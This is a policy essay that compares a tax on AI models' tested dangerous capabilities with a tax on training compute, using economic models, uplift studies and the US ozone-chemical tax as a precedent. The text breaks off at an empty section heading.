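# Taxing AI Models by Measured Dangerous Capability Instead of Training Compute

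## What a tax on dangerous capability would be

A capability levy charges AI developers according to the dangerous things their models can do. An assessor tests the model and assigns it a score or risk tier, which determines how much the developer owes. A developer whose model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would owe more than one whose model could not, even if both models cost the same to train. The better-known alternative is a compute levy, which is based on the number of computing operations used in training. No jurisdiction appears to tax dangerous capability, judging by surveys of AI taxation, and nobody seems to have published a detailed design for such a tax. One has to piece the idea together from the economics of pollution taxes and the safety tests that AI companies already run.

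### External harm and the corrective tax

A steel mill pays for its ore and workers but not for the illness its smoke causes downwind, so it makes more steel than it would if it bore that cost too. Economists call this cost an external harm, or externality. The standard remedy, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, is a corrective tax, a charge per unit equal to the harm that one more unit does to others. Suppose one more tonne of steel costs the neighbours $60. With a tax of $60 a tonne, a mill that would earn $40 from that tonne won't make it, while a mill that would earn $80 will still make it and pay the tax.

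Most of the harm from AI that the tax is meant to address has not happened, so the tax would have to be based on expected external harm, which is the size of the harm to others multiplied by its probability. If a hypothetical model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage to others, the corrective tax would be $10 million a year. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the tax should be $100 million, but there is no record of past catastrophes to show which probability is right. The tax should also count only marginal harm, meaning harm that would not happen without this particular model. A model that gives criminals nothing they cannot already download adds little harm.

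*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys possible taxes on AI and the harms each might correct. Faivre and Cen put catastrophic risk among the hardest harms to price, and they call capability, probability and expected harm all "inherently speculative" for such risks. That seems too pessimistic about capability, because testers can at least examine what a model can do today, whereas the chance that somebody will use it for mass murder is a guess. This difference is the main reason to consider taxing capability.

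A separate difficulty is that developers and regulators may disagree about the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that corrective taxes then fall short of the best achievable outcome if the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a trial in a restricted setting, then use the trial's results to decide whether to allow or withdraw the system. A developer's optimism would probably weaken a tax assessed before release less than a charge due only after an accident, because the developer would have to pay the tax even if it expected no accident. The tax would still depend on the regulator's estimate of the harm.

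A tax also doesn't forbid anything. One objection Faivre and Cen list is that firms may treat it as a fee for carrying on as before, which matters more when the damage is irreversible. They argue that irreversible harms should be priced near the start of the supply chain, and give the example of frontier models (the most advanced ones) being available without restrictions or guardrails. A tax on each use comes too late once such a model has been released.

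### What the tax is charged on

The base of a tax is the quantity that officials measure and multiply by a rate, such as litres for a petrol tax or profit for a company income tax. Faivre and Cen give three conditions for the base of a corrective tax. Officials must be able to verify it from records or reports, it should be as close as possible to the harmful activity, and the taxpayer must be able to reduce it, since otherwise the tax raises money without changing the taxpayer's behaviour. Their examples of bases for an AI tax are electricity, water, tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compute and AI-related profits, but not dangerous capability.

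The ideal tax base would be expected harm, but no one can measure it directly. Training compute and tested capability are both proxies for it, and they meet the three conditions to very different degrees.

Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications on a chip. As a rule of thumb, training the usual kind of language model takes about six operations per parameter per token of training text. Faivre and Cen put the training text of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, at 15 trillion tokens. For a version with 70 billion parameters, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An auditor can check that figure by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the operations per second each achieved.

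A FLOP tax is attractive to a tax authority because a developer has to plan and book computing in advance, so both sides can estimate the bill before the model exists. Two competent accountants should also reach nearly the same answer. Some of the evidence is held by outsiders. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, point out that large cloud companies already collect data on how much computing their customers consume and whether it is for training or everyday use. They rate a FLOP tax high on auditability, but also high on the risk of discouraging innovation. EU law already treats compute above a set threshold as a sign of a powerful model.

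A compute tax is harder to enforce across borders. An overview in the National Law Review describes chips, data centres and developers spread over many countries, and warns that firms could move their heaviest computing to wherever the tax is lowest. But it would still be clear what is being taxed, whereas the hard part of taxing dangerous capability is defining it.

### Testing for dangerous capability

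A capability evaluation tests what a model can do rather than what it usually does for its users. The three fields that matter most for severe harm are biology, cybersecurity and autonomy. In biology, testers ask the model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, have specialists probe it for dangerous advice, or run trials that compare the progress of participants who have the model with that of participants who have only the internet. In cybersecurity, they ask it to find flaws in software or break into practice networks. For autonomy, they give it long tasks, often in programming or AI research, and see how much it completes without help. Testers don't build actual weapons or attack actual power stations, so the results are indirect evidence of danger, and somebody has to judge how far success in the tests would carry over to the real world.

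The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Suppose a model breaks into two of ten practice systems when testers only ask it to, and into six when they supply hacking tools, let it keep notes and allow it fifty attempts. Both results are correct. The number of FLOP used in a finished training run, by contrast, doesn't depend on how much effort goes into counting them. A law that taxed capability would have to specify the tools, attempts and computing time allowed in testing, or the developer and the state would be measuring different things.

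Several developers have already turned such tests into categories that a tax could use. Their safety frameworks, which are company policies, set capability thresholds and the precautions for each. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels: High, for models that could widen existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open unprecedented ones. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first launch at High in cybersecurity, which the model's system card described as a precaution. On 1 September, in a post on the path to GPT-6 Astra, the company named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. Anthropic has two comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without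 safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

None of these designations requires the developer to pay the state. They commit it, under its own policy, to tighter security or restricted access. Designating a model "as a precaution" causes no problem in that setting, because a company that is unsure whether its model has reached High can protect it as if it had. A tax office, however, would need a rule on whether a developer owes the higher amount only when tests show that its model has crossed the threshold, or also when tests fail to rule that out.

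### Proposals that come close

The published scheme closest in form is an income tax on AI programs. In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025) proposes giving legal personality, like that of a corporation, to each program that learns from experience and that its programmers cannot fully control. The state could then tax the program separately from the rest of its owner's business. To get companies to cooperate, the law would hold an owner fully liable for everything the program does unless the owner puts it in a separate corporate shell. Assessors would build indices of harm, modeled on the environmental and social ratings that investors use for companies. These could measure the amount of copyrighted material in the training data or the number of false statements the program produces, and the tax would rise and fall with the results. The fuller law-review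 version, *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025), uses "harmfulness indices" to adjust the rate and assigns the revenue to the countries where the users live.

Avi-Yonah's proposal works much like a capability levy, with an official rating that feeds into a tax rate. But it would rate faults that present systems already show, including racial bias and bad medical advice, and he expressly sets aside artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at any task. He also chose an income tax, so a company with no profit would owe nothing even if its model were dangerous. Most of the businesses people think of as AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).

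*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, a 2025 draft by Eyal and Arbel, proposes tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe products, escalating tax penalties for developers who fail to comply, and public safety research funded by the penalties. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, explains that the penalties would include surcharges for preventable risks, such as when a company deploys a system that causes foreseeable harm to critical infrastructure. Because the surcharge applies only when a developer fails to meet a standard, one with a very capable model and excellent safety practice would pay none, whereas a capability levy might charge it heavily. Narotzki also reports that Eyal and Arbel worry that tax authorities lack both accepted measures of safety and the staff to apply them. The same concern applies to any levy on test results.

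Judging by its abstract, the version of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* published in the *SMU Law Review* in 2026 is gentler. It lists three mechanisms, and it proposes recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers rather than imposing escalating penalties on them. The amount recaptured depends on what the developer received and has no particular connection to how dangerous its model is. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel defend the softer approach on the grounds that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which matters to a government that believes it is in a race with China. A capability levy deliberately gives up that advantage by raising the cost of building certain abilities.

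Faivre and Cen do not propose a levy on capability either. They suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the biological and catastrophic risks of large models, but concede that such taxes would not price any particular harm. They consider a tax on developers whose models exceed some size or amount of compute brittle, since firms would restructure to stay under the threshold. They also discuss lower taxes for firms whose systems do well on public benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy, but warn that a firm might pass the test while changing little about the underlying risk. This tax break resembles a levy on dangerous capability, except that the developer wants a high score instead of a low one.

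Vincent (2026), in *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity*, proposes letting measured capability set a tax rate. He presumes that the more capable a system is, the more its owner has drawn on text, code and other data that the public created. Auditors would measure the capability, and the developer could lower the bill by showing that it had licensed its data. In his toy example, a system earns $10 billion a year above ordinary returns, and the law presumes that half of this comes from common data. If the developer proves that half of the relevant data was licensed or otherwise accounted for, the taxable amount falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. The tax does not consider danger, so skill at translation would count as much as skill at hacking. Cristian Trout's plan for compulsory public insurance does address danger by pricing fees to risk, but those fees are closer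 to a premium than to a tax.

### Taxes and bills now under discussion

Legislators have focused on other tax bases. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), an October catalogue of taxes that governments have enacted or could adopt, sorts them into data centres, chips, data, AI companies and products, automation, and general tax reform. No category is based on dangerous capability. Proposals in Congress range from token taxes to an excise on the energy that data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a token tax that would pay for housing, infrastructure and care work as automation spreads. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take 50 percent of the stock of AI companies with annual gross receipts of at least $200 million,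 Reason reports, so whether an AI company is covered would depend on its size. Virginia has already adopted a charge that Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first American tax tied directly to the electricity use of data centres.

A token tax falls on use, a robot tax on the replacement of workers, and a profit tax on earnings. A capability levy would fall on what a model could do if people misused it or lost control of it, even if the model had no customers, displaced no workers and lost money.

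When American bills refer to dangerous capability, they use it as grounds for stopping a model. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would restrict systems that show certain dangerous capabilities, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. It would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

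Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework for federal AI charters, though she had not introduced it as a bill by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a new authority that would manage federal testing and fund itself with charter fees from the companies it supervises. Those fees would be a tax on dangerous capability only if they rose with the assessed danger of a company's models.

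## Whether capability tracks risk better than training compute

The argument for taxing capability instead of compute is that capability is more closely linked to harm. Compute helps make a model capable, and a capable model may help somebody do harm, so a compute tax relies on both links and a capability tax only on the second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as the best first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine, but they call it a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for risks to society. Compute is much easier to measure, though, so it might still be the better basis for a tax if officials can only measure capability badly.

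### What an imperfect tax base costs

Compute and test scores are both proxies for the harm a regulator wants to tax. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, show that under certain conditions, the share of an ideal tax's benefit that a tax on a proxy can achieve equals the R-squared from a regression of true harm on the proxy. R-squared is the share of the variation in harm across products that a best-fitting straight line accounts for. It runs from 0, when the line accounts for none of the variation, to 1, when every product lies on the line.

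The result follows from the way losses grow when a tax is wrong. If the tax on a product is $10 below the harm it does, people buy some units that are worth less to them than their full cost to society. An error of $20 doubles the number of those units and also doubles the average loss on each, so the total loss is four times as large. Adding the losses across products therefore gives a sum of squared errors, which is exactly what a regression line minimises. The best available tax schedule is the regression line itself, and

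R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors under the imperfect tax) ÷ (sum of squared errors under a uniform tax).

The uniform tax in this formula charges every product the average harm. So R-squared measures how much better the imperfect tax does than the uniform tax, and doesn't count the benefit of having a tax at all.

Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018) set out the conditions in an earlier working paper. The harm from each unit of a product must not depend on the tax, and demand must change linearly with price. The errors in the tax must be unrelated to how strongly buyers react to price or to which products they treat as close substitutes. The market must also be competitive, with no other market failures, no new technology, and no products entering or leaving.

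Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. Few companies make the most advanced models, and the extra harm from one model depends on which others people can already get, so that harm would change if the tax kept a rival model off the market. Customers probably also switch most readily between models of similar ability, in which case R-squared overstates what a tax on ability achieves. Jacobsen and colleagues simulated the same problem for cars by making cars with similar fuel economy closer substitutes, and the true share of the gain fell from 24 percent to 19 percent. The formula also ignores developers who manipulate their results. It is still useful for ranking tax bases, but I wouldn't rely on its exact values.

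Two of their applications help show what matters in a tax base. Both concern American fuel-economy rules, which work like a tax on cars with poor official ratings. The ratings come from laboratory treadmill tests. The Environmental Protection Agency introduced a more accurate procedure in 2008, but the rules kept using the one from 1978. The new procedure raised individual cars' estimated lifetime fuel costs by between $500 and $4,250. Yet the R-squared from regressing the new ratings on the old ones is above 0.97, so a well-designed policy based on the old, noisy ratings would still secure more than 95 percent of the possible gain. Most of the error was a general tendency to overstate fuel economy, and a regulator who knows about it can correct for it in the tax rate.

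Ignoring how long cars last was much more costly. A car's lifetime emissions depend on how much fuel it burns per mile and how many miles people drive it before scrapping it. Using odometer readings from California's smog checks, Jacobsen and colleagues found that cars with the same fuel rating differed widely in lifetime mileage. A tax based on the rating alone achieved only about a quarter to a third of the possible gain. For 1990 model-year cars, they estimated a gain of $0.8 billion out of a possible $3.5 billion.

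A hazard score indicates how much a model could help one person who misuses it. The total harm also depends on how many such people can use the model, just as a car's total fuel use depends on how far it is driven as well as its fuel-economy rating. If the comparison with cars holds, ignoring how widely a model is available is a bigger problem than random error in the tests.

### An example with five models

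The table gives invented figures for five models, with all money in millions of dollars. Expected harm covers one year on the market. Each of the three taxes is the best straight-line schedule for its base.

| Model | Expected harm | Compute units | Tax on compute | True hazard score | Tax on true score | Measured score | Tax on measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 37.5 | 20 | 6.7 | 40 | 27.5 |
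| B | 40 | 2 | 50.0 | 60 | 50.0 | 60 | 50.0 |
| C | 50 | 3 | 62.5 | 60 | 50.0 | 40 | 27.5 |
| D | 70 | 1 | 37.5 | 80 | 71.7 | 80 | 72.5 |
| E | 80 | 3 | 62.5 | 80 | 71.7 | 80 | 72.5 |
| Sum of squared errors | | | 2,375 | | 183 | | 975 |
| R-squared | | | 0.21 | | 0.94 | | 0.68 |

A uniform tax of $50 million, the average harm, would leave squared errors of 3,000. The compute levy removes only 21 percent of that. Its largest error is for model D, which took as little compute to train as A and so owes the same $37.5 million, although its expected harm is seven times A's. A levy on true hazard scores removes 94 percent. With the scores that the tests actually produce, the reduction falls to 68 percent, mostly because the tests overrate A and underrate C by 20 points each. That is still more than three times the reduction from the compute levy.

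Tests would have to be very inaccurate to cancel the advantage. If testing errors are random and unrelated to the true score, they multiply R-squared by the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the measured ones. To bring R-squared from 0.94 down to 0.21, the errors would need about 3.5 times the variance of the true scores. The true scores here have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the errors would need a standard deviation of about 41. A test with errors that large would be close to useless on a scale from 0 to 100, since a model whose true score was 60 could easily score 20.

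Even with perfect tests, the wrong tax rate could do the same damage. The best rate in the example is about $1.08 million per point, but we can calculate it only because the table lists every model's true harm. If the regulator keeps the average bill at $50 million but sets the rate 88 percent too high, at about $2.04 million per point, the capability levy does no better than the compute levy. A rate 88 percent too low is equally bad. At twice the best rate, the capability levy does no better than charging everyone the same. The compute levy also needs a correct rate, and the comparison assumes one. But nobody has a list of true harms for real models, and I think this weakens the case for a capability levy more than noisy tests do.

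The example also can't show that capability tracks risk better than compute does, because I chose figures in which hazard scores follow harm closely and compute doesn't. We need evidence about the two links to tell whether real models fit this pattern.

### From compute to capability

Bigger training runs generally produce more capable models. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts text, and better prediction tends to bring wider abilities. Heim and Koessler argue that this makes a compute measure hard to dodge, because a developer who trains with less compute will usually get a weaker model. This would be an advantage in a tax, since developers who used less compute to avoid it would tend to build less dangerous models.

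However, developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Under the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a Griffin model would owe less than a sixth of the compute tax on a standard model with the same number of parameters. The paper also describes "mixture of experts" models, which send each input through only part of the network and so need fewer operations than standard models of the same size.

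Such gains are less of a problem for a levy than for a fixed threshold if all developers make them at the same pace. If every model in the example needed half as much compute, the regulator could double the rate, and each developer would owe the same amount as before. R-squared would still be 0.21. A threshold goes out of date even when compute remains a good guide to capability, because training runs keep growing. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Grok 3 was the first model to pass that mark, in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

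R-squared falls when progress is uneven, with some developers needing much less compute than others to reach the same ability. The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and gets much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Model D in the example could be a distilled copy of E. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, originally covered models distilled from very large ones, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed this provision. A compute levy could count the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total. It would then need a rule for cases where another company owns the larger model, or where twenty small models were distilled from the same one.

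Work done after the main training run can also raise capability without adding much compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other later improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they know of. Even a levy that counted every operation would therefore increase very little for some large gains in capability. These figures are from 2024 or earlier, and developers may now use proportionately more compute at this stage.

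Reasoning models add a third complication, because they do much of their computing while answering a question. Giving such a model more time on a hard problem can improve its answer without changing its training compute. A capability test can detect this improvement, but only if the testers let the model use as much computing as a determined attacker would.

It seems clear that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. For the same reasons, a compute levy would undercharge distilled models and models that rely on heavy computing when they run. The overall size of the effect is much less clear. Neither Maldonado nor Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quantify it, and a regulator choosing between the two levies would need an estimate.

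### From capability to harm

The second link is harder to study because researchers can't run an experiment in which people attempt mass murder. The nearest substitute is to test whether AI helps beginners do legitimate work that uses similar skills. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the testing organisation METR (2026). An assessor who had only that result would probably have given o3 a high hazard score.

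Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of ability carries over to the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked independently on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

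Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through each task before failing. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

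Experts had expected a bigger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts gave a novice a 27 percent chance of success on the core tasks with AI and 12 percent without. A regulator who set the tax using those forecasts would have assumed that AI more than doubled a novice's chances.

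However, the trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also beginners with four hours of training in how to use AI, rather than the most worrying users, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

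Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as those with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The study was small, with 10 participants from outside the sciences and 47 from science and engineering, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Several of the same models were used in the laboratory trial, which found no clear benefit. The models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so a hazard score based on a model's own answers would have overstated what these novices could do with it.

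A reanalysis from November 2026 suggests that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text, explains only part of the gap. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the AI group's chats and notebooks for the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to pick the right fragments before starting the bench work. The original study had counted 56 people as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had also requested wrong fragments, and only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part could have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

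Much of the failure, then, came before the practical work, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is evidence only about the advice, and there doesn't yet seem to be a comparable laboratory trial of people using 2026 models. If they are right, though, a tax rate based on the 2025 trial would already be too low. The finding that models often gave wrong advice also supports taxing capability in one respect, because it means the expert-level exam scores did not reveal a weakness that a better test could have caught. Tests of how well beginners do with a model's help should track harm more closely than tests of the model alone, although they are slower and much more expensive.

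### When a high score means little harm

Even a perfect test of what a model can do for an attacker would leave out most of what determines expected harm. Harm also depends on how many people with access to the model would attempt an attack, what they could have achieved without the model, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Safeguards may also stop an attacker from using an ability the model has.

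The tax should count marginal harm, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what people could do without AI. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. That makes good advice from a model more worrying. But it also means that some people could succeed without AI, as five of the internet-only participants did in the laboratory trial, which reduces the marginal harm.

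The number of attackers with access can matter more than anything the test measures. Suppose that models D and E both have a true hazard score of 80, that each raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and that a successful attack does $10 billion of damage. If seven would-be attackers can get hold of D and eight can get hold of E, the expected harms are $70 million and $80 million, as in the table. If E's developer then lets anyone download it and 80 would-be attackers do, its expected harm rises to $800 million, but its hazard score stays at 80.

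With that one change, the R-squared for true hazard scores falls from 0.94 to 0.26, while the R-squared for compute rises from 0.21 to 0.32, so the compute levy now does better. This is partly luck, because E is one of the two models with the most compute, and compute would have done badly if everyone had downloaded D instead. But it shows that taxing capability can lose its advantage even when the tests are free of error.

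One remedy is to multiply the hazard score by some measure of exposure, just as a better car tax would multiply fuel use per mile by expected mileage. Heim and Koessler similarly suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, but they point out that nobody knows this number before a model is released. A tax assessed before release would have to rely on a forecast, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may never find out how many people have it.

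## From test results to a tax bill

Since 1990 the United States has taxed chemicals that damage the ozone layer by multiplying each chemical's rated harmfulness by the number of pounds sold. A tax on dangerous AI capabilities would need much the same inputs, but people would have to set most of them by judgement instead of chemistry.

### The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

Under the statute, as it appears in OpenJurist's *26 USC 4681*, the tax on a pound of any listed chemical is

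base amount × ozone-depletion factor.

The base amount is the same for every chemical. Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995* gives it as $3.35 a pound in 1993, rising by $1 a year until 1995 and by 45 cents a year after that. The factor compares a chemical's effect on ozone with that of CFC-11, which has a factor of 1. The Internal Revenue Code's *Definitions and special rules* list 20 chemicals, from methyl chloroform at 0.1 to Halon-1301 at 10. In 1995 the tax was therefore about 54 cents a pound for methyl chloroform and $53.50 a pound for Halon-1301.

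Congress could write Halon-1301's ozone-depletion factor into law because every pound of the chemical behaves the same way, so no one has to test each shipment. All 20 taxed chemicals also do the same kind of damage, so their effects can be added together. Ten pounds of CFC-11 destroy about as much ozone as one pound of Halon-1301, and the tax on each is the same. AI models differ from one another, so each would need testing, and the harms they might cause, such as an epidemic or a power cut, have no common unit except money.

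The initial tax of $1.37 a pound, in 1990 and 1991, was about twice the price of the chemicals, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR). Businesses reported selling or using 375 million pounds of the chemicals in 1993 and 135 million in 1995. Revenue fell from $757 million to $515 million over the same period, although the tax's base amount per pound rose by 60 percent.

Accounts differ on how much of this the tax caused. Hoerner credits it with stimulating cuts well beyond those required by the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on these chemicals. Boroshok credits the fast decline to the Clean Air Act, which ended CFC production at the start of 1996, and to the industry's work on substitutes. *Ozone Depleting Chemicals Tax*, part of an audit guide for tax inspectors, attributes the higher prices to both the tax and the reduced supply. The government also limited output, and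 Milne (2011) notes in *Environmental Taxation in the United States* that a system of tradable permits covered the same chemicals. Such a limit raises the price even without a tax, by making the chemicals scarce. If scarcity would push the price of a pound from $2 to $10, a $5 tax might not raise it further, because the tax takes money that the producer would otherwise have kept. The American experience is therefore good evidence that officials can administer a tax on weighted hazard, but much weaker evidence that the tax reduced the hazard.

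A rate that rises every January also gives dealers a reason to stock up in December, so the law includes a "floor stocks" tax. Anyone, other than the maker or importer, who holds the chemicals for sale or further manufacture on 1 January owes the difference between the new rate and the tax already paid. Inventories still grew by 35 percent during 1993 and another 7 percent during 1994, to 62 million pounds. Boroshok attributes this to the coming ban on production. The floor stocks tax removed only the profit from buying before a rate rise, so dealers could still profit by stockpiling chemicals that would soon be illegal to make.

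AI developers could do something similar by releasing models before a levy began. Sammet and Wale propose taxing AI training by the amount of data and the size of the model. They concede that companies with existing models would have a strong market advantage, since the tax would not apply retroactively. A floor stocks rule would remove much of this advantage by charging every model still in service on the starting date.

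### From tests to a score

A legislature would first have to decide which harms count. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts, reports that regulators and AI companies agree on the threat from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and increasingly worry about loss of control. The memo describes damage to fundamental rights and to public information as inherently hard to quantify. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxing privacy violations and discrimination may be wrong in principle, because a price implies that some amount of violation is acceptable. A tax limited to biology, cybersecurity and autonomy would avoid that objection and cover the fields in which developers already test for severe harm.

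The tests come next. Caputo and colleagues contrast tests of general skill, such as mathematics problems, with tests of how much a model improves on a baseline like an internet search. Comparisons with a baseline come closer to marginal harm. One way to turn such a comparison into a score from 0 to 100 is

hazard score = 100 × (success with the model − success without it) ÷ (expert success − success without it).

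Suppose novices complete 10 percent of a set of tasks using only the internet and 34 percent with the model's help, and experts complete 70 percent. The score is 100 × 24 ÷ 60, or 40.

The elicitation standard could limit the testers' effort, for example to a published set of tools and $20,000 of computing per task. Different laboratories could then reproduce the result, but an ability that takes $30,000 to draw out would go untaxed. Alternatively, the assessor could use the best result anyone has achieved. This is closer to what a determined attacker could do, but the developer's bill could rise whenever an outsider found a better method. Under either rule, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Caputo and colleagues note this weakness in capability tests generally.

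The assessor also has to write harder tasks once most models complete nearly all the existing ones, and a score of 60 on the new set may not indicate the same capability as a 60 on the old set. Running both sets on the same few models would let the assessor align the two scales. The ozone tax never needed this step, because the chemistry of Halon-1301 doesn't change.

An apparently easier option is to use an existing index of general capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Such an index can compare models that did not all take the same tests. If model A took tests 1 and 2 and model B took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 show how the two models compare, which helps to estimate the difficulty of tests 1 and 3. The calculation assumes that one underlying ability explains most of the results.

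That assumption is a poor fit for a tax on danger. Skill at geometry raises a general index as readily as skill at planning a cyberattack does. A small model built for biological research might have a low general score and a high hazard score. Caputo and colleagues warn that assessors can miss risks when a model's abilities are "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. The scale is also partly arbitrary. Adding 100 points to every model's result would leave the index just as accurate, but at a tax of $10 million per point, it would add $1 billion to every bill. A general index could still help an assessor decide which models to test first.

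### Adding domains or taking the worst one

Each model now has three scores, which the assessor must reduce to one figure to set the levy. The assessor could average the scores, weighted by how much damage each field could do, or use only the highest. The two methods can give very different results. The table compares two invented models, assuming that expected harm in each field is $1 million a year at a score of zero and doubles with every ten points.

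| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Autonomy | Average score | Highest score | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 90 | $528 million |
| G | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | $96 million |

With equal weights, both models average 50 and owe the same tax, although F's expected harm is five and a half times G's. Taxing by the highest score ranks them correctly but ignores two thirds of the harm from G. The accurate method is to convert each score into expected harm and add the results, since damage from a cyberattack comes on top of damage from an epidemic. The average would work if harm rose in a straight line with the score instead of doubling, and at the same rate in each field. The choice of method therefore depends on how harm rises with the score, which nobody has measured for real models.

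The two methods also give developers different incentives. If only the highest score counts, a developer whose model scores 70 in biology and 65 in cybersecurity saves nothing by reducing the cybersecurity score to 20. With a weighted average, lowering any score reduces the tax, so the developer will start with the points that cost least to remove, which may not be the most dangerous ones. Neither method accounts for combinations of capabilities. A model that can find flaws in software and also work for days without supervision is probably more dangerous than its separate scores indicate, because it could carry out an attack that would otherwise need a skilled team.

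Weights are easier to justify for cybersecurity than for biology or loss of control. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is well suited to numerical estimates, because victims already report many attacks and minor harms are likely to appear before major ones. Biology has no comparable series of small incidents, and the severity of losing control of a model is even harder to estimate. A legislature that gave biology five times the weight of cybersecurity would be making a political judgement, however precise the numbers.

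### Rates, tiers and notches

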